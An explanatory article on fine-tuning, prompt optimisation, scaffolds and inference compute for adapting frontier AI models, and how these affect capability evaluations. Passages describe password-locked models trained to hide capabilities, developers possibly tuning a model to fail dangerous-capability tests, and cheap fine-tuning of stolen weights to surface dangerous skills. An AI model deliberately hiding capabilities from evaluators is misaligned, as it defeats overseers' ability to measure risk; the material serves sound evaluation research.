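# Fine-tuning and other ways to adapt frontier AI models to a task domain, and who can afford them

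## What does it mean to elicit a capability from a model?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and other data and can attempt almost any task described to it in words. Its first attempt at specialised work is often well short of its best. To follow a hospital's reporting conventions or write in an obscure programming language, it may need tools, a better description of the task, more computing time, or further training on examples. *Domain adaptation* means changing a model, or the system around it, so that it does better on one kind of specialised task. *Elicitation* means any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. The two use largely the same methods but can have quite different purposes, and the purpose affects how one should read a test score.

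### Weights, prompts and training

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The *weights* are the numbers inside the calculation that determine how the model responds. A large model has many billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while it answers. The *prompt* is the input text, which can include a question, instructions, worked examples and whole documents. Someone who wants better answers can rewrite the prompt, change the weights or improve the *scaffold* (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. *Inference compute* is the computation a model uses while it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

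Training sets a model's weights in two broad stages. In *pre-training*, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. *Post-training* is what the developer does to the weights after that, including training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an already trained model, whoever does it. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs paired with the answers the model should give. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

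The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. At that price, no hospital or university department will pre-train a frontier model, so each will have to adapt someone else's. The report also finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute rather than from larger models alone.

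Whoever holds a model's weights decides who can train it. The developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps the weights on its own machines or a cloud provider's, and everyone else sends prompts and receives answers. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer uses the result without receiving its weights. The developer chooses which models and data to allow, and can withdraw the service. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. A user with enough hardware can then train it in any way, on data that never leave the building, and nobody can recall the copy. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones in capability by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A firm building a tool can often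 accept that gap, but someone who has to say what the newest closed model can do needs to test that model itself.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define three terms for describing a model's capabilities, such as translating French. The definitions are informal because they knew of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if some prompt would elicit it but they do not know which one.

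Their example is translating single French words into English. Suppose a bare request produces poor answers, but telling the model to imitate a professional translator produces good ones. The second prompt contains no French, so the vocabulary must have come from the weights, and the model already had the skill. Now suppose someone pastes a French–English dictionary into the prompt instead. The answers improve just as much, but this shows only that the model can look words up.

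Much depends on what counts as "reasonable" here, and some cases fall in between. For example, a prompt might include ten translated words to show the format. Those ten words no longer count as evidence that the model can translate, but if it then translates a thousand other words correctly, the prompt cannot have supplied those translations. Testing on material that the elicitation did not contain is a practical solution for both prompts and training.

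Two recent papers illustrate how far the ability a model exhibits can fall short of the ability it has, without anyone intending it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two ways of testing a model's grammar: reading off the probabilities it assigns to text, and asking it through a prompt. In Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the difference in accuracy for the best-resourced languages was 0.473 in the version with one billion weights and 0.070 in the version with 27 billion. The small model had a good deal of grammar in its weights that questions did not bring out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on questions as originally phrased with the share it gets right under at least one paraphrase, and reports a substantial gap. Luck can inflate the second figure, however. A program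 guessing at random among four options, separately for each of ten wordings, would be right at least once 94% of the time.

Whether a capability is hidden depends on who is testing for it, so two auditors can test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it has the capability. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, there might always be a hard-to-find prompt that works better than any the testers tried. They deliberately created such cases by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

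### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

The translator prompt elicits an ability, while the dictionary teaches one, at least for the length of one conversation. Eliciting and teaching become much harder to tell apart once someone can change the model's weights. If a model translates badly before fine-tuning on French examples and well afterwards, it might already have had the vocabulary, or it might have learned it from the examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from exactly the same score, and that in both cases the score can rise with more training data.

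One clue is how much information the training had to put in. Ten examples cannot contain the vocabulary of a language, so a model that translates thousands of unseen words after ten examples must have had those words in its weights. If it needs thousands of word pairs and then does well only on those, the training taught it. Donoway and colleagues turn this intuition into a quantity. For each training example they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example (roughly, the number of bits needed to encode the right answer, given the model's predictions) and subtract the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. The sum over all examples is the *excess description length*, an estimate of how much usable structure went from the data into the weights:

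EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − final loss on unseen examples]

Training on random labels gives a value near zero because the labels don't help with new cases. The paper's toy models also show that a large gain from a few examples doesn't always indicate elicitation, because a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule. If a skill rests on one compact rule, a few examples might have taught it. Vocabulary is an arbitrary list, so a large gain from a few examples does point to elicitation there.

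Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation by the behaviours a model can produce rather than by the data. They call the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training its *accessible support*. The budget matters because a language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of text, so without a limit nearly every behaviour would count. Training that makes behaviours inside the set more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation.

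Reinforcement training shows why the two are easy to confuse. The usual method rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome of the training is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

so each answer's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take invented numbers: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for correct answers is then about 22,000. If the model originally answered correctly once in a thousand attempts, it now does so about 96% of the time, which on a benchmark would look like a brand-new skill. If it was originally correct once in a billion attempts, the same formula gives about 0.002%, and in practice the training would probably never come across a correct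 attempt to reward. The method is identical in the two cases, and only the starting point differs.

Li and Liu therefore reject the common shorthand that supervised fine-tuning merely imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. Supervised examples from a stronger model can teach abilities the trained model would not have reached by itself, and reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model may only amplify abilities it already had. They also acknowledge that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no unique measure, since it depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring and the computing budget. A skill that appears once in ten thousand attempts is within reach of a laboratory that can afford a hundred thousand, but not of a graduate student who can afford fifty.

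The line between eliciting a capability and teaching a new one is very blurry, and how much it matters depends on who might get hold of the model. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possessing a capability covers what people could extract through prompts, but not what users who can train the model could easily elicit by fine-tuning. If the weights are public or might be stolen, a dangerous skill that appears after an afternoon of cheap training matters whether the training elicited it or taught it. The distinction still helps in estimating the cost. Eliciting a latent ability may take very little data and compute, as Donoway and colleagues note, so people with few resources may be able to do it. Teaching a new ability takes more, and the amount is easier to predict.

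### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance an evaluator measured and the performance that better elicitation would have reached. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with a bare prompt, and 65% when someone gives it a command line and has it check its work. The gap in the first measurement is at least 25 percentage points, and may be larger because even better elicitation might raise the score above 65%.

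A measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that succeeds at a task can do it in that setup, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, scaffold or budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation method. The audit cites 2024 work by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in which changing the elicitation on certain multi-step tasks affected the results much more than changing the model version.

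The bound fails when a score is too high because the model memorised the solutions during training, guessed well, or benefited from a faulty scoring script. It also covers only performance on the test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results on pre-deployment tests often seem to overstate practical utility.

Nobody can try every prompt and every scaffold, so an evaluator has to decide how much effort is enough. In guidelines from March 2024, METR proposed that the score should reflect what is likely to be accessible "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR argued that testing a model exactly as it comes would understate the risk, because a thief or a member of staff could fine-tune it, a large public will try many prompts and tools, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test. Some failures are spurious,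 such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds, and the evaluator should fix these and rerun the task, or even count the attempt as a success. Others look real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and they stand if honest efforts to remove them fail. Some fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. For example, checking every step may rescue one task but use up the budget on the next. METR described all this as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

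### Who adapts models, and with what access

A company with its own data, say an insurer with twenty years of claims, wants a better product. It does not care whether fine-tuning elicited the skill or taught it. It can train on nearly every example it owns and stop as soon as the tool is worth the money. A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a funded non-profit evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research, mostly wants a more accurate measurement of what a model can do, often of a dangerous capability. If these evaluators stop early, they will report that a model is safer than it is, and training on the test tasks would spoil the result. University groups may want either a better tool or a better measurement. Many are trying to establish what models can do in medicine, law or chemistry, with far less money than the institutes and usually as ordinary customers. The developer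 wants both a product that sells and a sound basis for deciding whether to release it, and only the developer starts with the weights. Everyone else who tests the model is an *external evaluator*, whether or not they have an agreement with the developer.

What external evaluators can do depends on their access to the model. *Black-box access* lets them only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box access* also lets them see some of the model's internals, such as token probabilities, or train it in limited ways. *White-box access* lets them see all the internals, including the weights, and train the model without restriction.

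Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Papers disagree about what "grey-box" and "white-box" mean, particularly where training is involved. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts the ability to fine-tune as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and the freedom to rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines what training aims for, as white-box. This second version fits commercial fine-tuning services better, since their customers train a model without seeing its internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, "grey-box" means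 access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals or to training. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" may therefore have been able to fine-tune the model, or may only have read its logs.

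## How far can a model be adapted without training it?

A customer with only black-box access cannot change a model's weights but can change the instructions, the documents and examples in the prompt, the tools, and how long the model may work before answering. These changes can take anywhere from an hour of writing to months of software engineering. The gains range from zero to very large, and depend largely on whether the original setup was keeping the model from using an ability it already had.

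In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such improvements on a common scale by asking how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same benefit from a bigger model. If a model trained with compute C performs as well, once enhanced, as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance as much as using five times the training compute would have.

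| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Retrieving text similar to the input | Over 43 on one next-word-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
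| A scaffold that plans, remembers and retries | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These are rough historical figures. Davidson and colleagues based them on results in other papers, ran no new experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have also built some of the methods into their models since then. OpenAI, for example, now trains its models to reason privately before they reply, so asking one to think step by step probably helps much less than it did in 2023.

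### Instructions and worked examples

The cheapest method is prompting, which needs only someone who understands the task well enough to describe it, and perhaps a handful of solved cases. A hospital that wants radiology summaries in its own format can list the headings, say what to leave out and paste in three good examples. This specifies what the hospital wants, but doesn't make the model any better at radiology.

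The 2024 elicitation guidelines from METR, formerly ARC Evals, distinguish gaps that a prompt can fill from real limitations. A model may lack a few facts that matter for every task, such as today's date or how its tools work, and a short text at the top of each prompt can supply them. METR counted missing technical expertise and missing task-specific hints as real limitations because no single text could make up for them.

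Evaluators can also easily fool themselves by editing a prompt until the score goes up, since the prompt may end up fitting the quirks of those particular questions. METR therefore divided the tasks into a development set and a test set. Evaluators find the most important causes of failure on the development set, fix them and run the tasks again. They stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five biggest if new types keep appearing. They then run the test set, where they may still fix spurious failures but not real ones. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to find one.

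### Letting a program write the prompt

Prompt optimisers automate this editing. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built one of the best-known examples. Its user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks and a scoring function, preferably one that also returns comments such as compiler errors or the criteria that an answer failed. GEPA sets some of the tasks aside for comparing prompts and then repeats a loop:

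1. It picks a prompt from its pool, runs it on a small batch of tasks and records what the model did.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the records, the scores and the comments, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
3. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score has not improved, it discards the revision. If it has, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the tasks it set aside.

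When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on those tasks. Until then, it keeps every prompt that does best on at least one task and picks one at random to revise, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Always revising the prompt with the best average so far tends to get the search stuck on one idea. Over four benchmarks, GEPA's approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always revising the leader.

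The resulting prompts can be quite specific. One benchmark, HotpotQA, has questions that need facts from several documents, and the starting prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query. The optimised prompt told it to search for what the first document had left out. For instance, if that document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. With prompts like this throughout the system, the HotpotQA score of Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion weights, rose from 42.3% to 62.3%.

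Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement fine-tuning, on the same model and six benchmarks. The model's average score was 45.2 before either method was applied, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at the tasks, while GEPA used fewer than 4,000 on average. GRPO scored higher only on AIME, a mathematics competition, with 38% against GEPA's 32%.

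This is good evidence that searching for a prompt works better than GRPO when the number of attempts is small. It is weaker evidence about how far each method can go. GRPO barely changed the HotpotQA score and slightly lowered the score on another benchmark, which suggests that 24,000 attempts were not enough for it. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands.

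Later work by some of the same people supports that reading. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including Agrawal, ran GEPA alone, reinforcement learning alone and the two in alternation, mostly on Qwen3 8B and for much longer. They state that prompt optimisation by itself typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. The combination did best. They estimated that accuracy at predicting a piece of code's output would level off at 47.4% with both methods and 43.0% with reinforcement learning alone. On a hard fact-checking task, the estimates were 25.0% and 17.3%. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, 2025) likewise found a 5% gain from adding reinforcement learning to prompt optimisation. So a researcher who can only write prompts gets much of the benefit early and cheaply, but probably not all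 of it. These comparisons used models far smaller than frontier ones, so it remains open how the methods would compare on a frontier model.

Some of the improvement from a prompt optimiser comes from better answer formatting rather than better problem-solving. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that the optimiser GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% on a set of 500 maths problems. This was partly because the new prompt specified the answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals, so some problems the model had already been solving were now marked correct.

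Prompt search also needs enough training examples. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had only 30, and a cluster of similar failures dominated its diagnosis, so the prompt it produced favoured a narrow strategy that failed on new questions. A fixed instruction to reason step by step, with no optimisation, scored 70% on a maths task, higher than every optimiser of GEPA's kind in that comparison.

Researchers disagree about whether a prompt optimised for one model works on others. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found no reliable transfer, and a hand-written prompt beat the optimised one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks tested. The paper's scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests small test sets, so I don't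 think it settles the question.

Optimising the prompt can improve a weak model but still leave it weak. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to optimise a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for spotting faulty citations. Haiku improved but still did worse than frontier models using the default prompt. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made Qwen3 8B better at tic-tac-toe but left it well short of a reference player, and the paper suggests that closing the rest of the gap requires changing the weights. That conclusion may be too strong, because a complete strategy for tic-tac-toe fits on a page, so there may be a good enough prompt that GEPA did not find.

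### Retrieving documents

When the model lacks facts, the user can supply them. In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval suits price lists, case law, drug guidelines and anything that has changed since the model's training. The user needs the documents in searchable form, the right to send them to whoever runs the model, and a search that finds the relevant passages.

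The document search is often the weak point, and rewriting the prompt may not help. *FAPO* (2026) describes an optimiser that edits prompts first and changes the surrounding software only when prompt edits are not enough. On HoVer, a benchmark of claims that take several documents to check, the optimiser traced the failures to documents that the system had not retrieved. It changed the system to search in four or five rounds instead of three and to send several queries at once.

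Agrawal and colleagues give an example of how much technical documents can help. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write code for a new type of AMD chip, and measured how fully the code used the chip's vector hardware. With up to ten rounds of corrections, average use was 4.25%. Retrieving passages from technical manuals raised it to 16.33%. GEPA reached 30.52% with no retrieval while the model was writing, though the optimiser could look up manual sections that matched the compiler's error messages and work their lessons into the prompt. It also tuned its prompts on the same tasks it was scored on, so the result is useful to someone who needs those particular pieces of code but is weak evidence of how well it would do on other chips.

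Retrieval gives a model text to read, so it helps less with expertise that is hard to write down. A search can find a drug's maximum dose in a manual, but it can't find a paragraph that conveys a radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow, which comes from thousands of labelled scans.

### Tools and scaffolds

A model can use tools such as a calculator, a web browser or a command line for work it does badly on its own. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a 6.7-billion-weight model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools outperformed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and maths. The scaffold around the tools also determines what the model sees at each step, and building a good one takes programming skill and a lot of patient reading of failed runs.

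Under METR's guidelines, a fair test must at least give the model room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to manage tasks too long for its *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. In 2026, the third requirement made a very large difference to results on one of the best-known AI benchmarks.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, not just the share of games it solves.

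The memory problem became apparent with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output tokens.

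OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize then ran the comparison itself on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on non-public games under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

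| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter: score (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |

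The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the difference is 35.9 points. Astra with its reasoning switched off but its memory intact still beat Astra at maximum effort under the Standard harness by 34 points. The Adapter runs were also cheaper, presumably because a model that retains its conclusions does not have to work them out again.

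The Standard harness gives models from rival companies the same plain interface, so 62.7% is the fairer number for ranking Astra against them. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter lets Astra use the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it, so 99.9% is the better lower bound on what Astra can do. The 37-point gain required no training, and an evaluator who ran only the Standard harness would have missed it.

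Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own reports did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The harness also doesn't fully explain Astra's higher score. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. Better memory helps a model retain good ideas it would otherwise forget, but Astra evidently also produced more of them than Sol.

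### Repeated attempts

Another option is to leave the setup alone and spend more inference compute, and the simplest way to do that is to let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on one try in ten (p = 0.1) has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries (k = 20).

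Repeated tries only help someone who can tell which one succeeded. A programmer can run each version of the code against a set of tests and keep one that passes. But if a patient gets twenty diagnoses and two are right, picking one at random gives a 10% chance of being right, which is no better than getting a single diagnosis. Taking the most common answer can help if the wrong answers are scattered, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake.

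The formula also overstates a model's success when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 10%, but twenty attempts at each task solve only about 49% of the tasks, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much recognising the right answer matters. The researchers let six frontier models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. In one condition the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only confirmation that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

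Even the 9.3 is generous, because the study counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, so the model didn't have to identify its best answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

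The same caution applies to splitting a fixed budget into ten shorter, separate runs. On HealthBench, one long run succeeded 50% of the time, while at least one of ten short runs succeeded 78% of the time, but a doctor without the answer key would not get those 28 points. The gain was under 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems. Those tasks need long, connected work, so ten short runs may all end before making useful progress.

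### Longer runs and the cyber results

Letting a single run go on for longer helped in some fields and hardly at all in others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, from one million to ten million tokens, and scores rose by 11.7 points on average, though on only twelve problems. Raising the budget from 64,000 to five million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. HealthBench scores also rose by only 0.3 points with the scaffold used, despite an increase from 16,000 tokens to ten million. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the grading may have been unable to register further improvement.

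Small token budgets have misled evaluators most clearly in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes March 2026 tests with the security company Irregular, in which about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeats. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

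AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, explains why a cap on tokens gives a misleading measure of what a model can do. On cyber and software tasks, the compute a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

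The token cap also changes how quickly models seem to improve. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the newest models, this was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an exploit has succeeded.

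## How does fine-tuning adapt a model to a specialised domain?

Fine-tuning adapts a model by changing its weights, so the adaptation carries over to every request. Prompts, tools and longer runs don't change the weights, so the user has to supply what they add each time. A hospital with 5,000 signed radiology reports can show a model a few of them in a prompt, but it can fine-tune the model on all of them.

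### Supervised fine-tuning

Suppose the hospital wants a model to turn a radiologist's dictated notes into a report in the house style. Supervised fine-tuning takes four steps:

1. The hospital collects pairs, each with dictated notes as the input and the signed report as the answer. It keeps some of the pairs out of the training.
2. The training software runs the model over a pair and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the signed report, given the notes and the tokens before it. With x for the notes and yₜ for the report's token number t, the *loss* is L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).
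3. The software works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for all the pairs, often going through the whole set two or three times.
4. The hospital checks the model on the pairs it held out. If the loss keeps falling on the training pairs but rises on the others, the model has started to memorise, and the hospital should go back to an earlier copy.

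A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore mostly improves the model's predictions of tokens it did not expect, such as the hospital's own headings and abbreviations.

Google Cloud, which sells supervised fine-tuning of some Gemini models, recommends it for behaviour that is hard to describe in a prompt, such as writing chat summaries that replace people's names with numbered placeholders. It also suggests turning the model's private reasoning off or to its lowest setting for the tuned task, because the training examples contain answers without any reasoning. Doing so saves money, but the lack of reasoning in the examples is also a limitation of the method. For example, a pathologist's label on a slide gives the diagnosis but not the reasons for it, so the model has to find its own way from the slide to the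 diagnosis, and may find a bad one.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Some tasks have many good answers, and some have answers that are much easier to check than to write. Reinforcement fine-tuning suits both. The grader can be a set of software tests, an answer key or another model that applies a list of criteria. Training repeats a loop:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The grader gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*.
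3. The software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight pass, and a pass earns 1, the average is 0.25. The passing attempts end up with +0.75 each and the failing ones with −0.25.
4. The software changes the weights to make the tokens of the above-average attempts more probable and those of the below-average attempts less probable.

When trainers penalise the model for drifting away from the starting model, they subtract the penalty from the reward. If an answer y had probability p₀(y) in the starting model and has probability p(y) now, the penalty is β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)), where β is again the strength of the penalty. The reward for an answer that has become ten times as probable therefore falls by 2.3β.

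When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning provides only about one bit of information per attempt, even when an attempt succeeds. This is because each attempt yields a single score, whereas a supervised example can teach the model something at every token.

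### LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, and for each one the software has to keep extra numbers in memory to track how it should move. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A model's weights sit mostly in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, which it builds from two much thinner matrices:

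W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction. The *rank* r is small. LoRA trains the r(d + k) numbers in B and A, while full fine-tuning would train dk. With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67.1 million, or 0.4% as many.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the correction can change every entry, but not independently. At rank 1, every row of the correction is a multiple of one row, and at rank 16, every row is a mixture of the same 16 rows. LoRA works if adapting to a new task mostly needs changes this simple. Training starts with B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

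*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that on GPT-3 it cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. It saves less computation than memory. For a square weight matrix W with N rows and columns, one step of full fine-tuning takes about N² multiplications to run the model forwards, N² to pass the error signal back and N² to work out the changes to W. LoRA still does the first two but needs far fewer multiplications for the third, so Thinking Machines puts its total computation at slightly over two-thirds of that for full fine-tuning. The trained part, called an *adapter*, is small enough that one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many customers' adapters.

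Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models from the open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, which happened sooner at low ranks. Past that point, the loss kept falling, but more slowly. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, where many examples are processed for each update.

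Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on details that earlier users often got wrong. The adapter has to cover all the network's layers, but the original paper recommended using it only on the attention layers, which move information between tokens. LoRA also needs a learning rate (the size of each step) about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate would make LoRA look worse than it is.

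For reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, and the estimate of one bit per attempt explains why. One experiment used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, contains three million numbers. However, people tend to draw a broader conclusion than this evidence supports. All the reinforcement learning experiments were in mathematics, the supervised ones compared losses rather than success at tasks, and Thinking Machines openly wants fine-tuning to spread. A researcher with a few thousand examples probably loses little by using LoRA, but one who wants to teach a model all of a country's case law might lose quite a lot.

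### Raw text, teacher models and soft prompts

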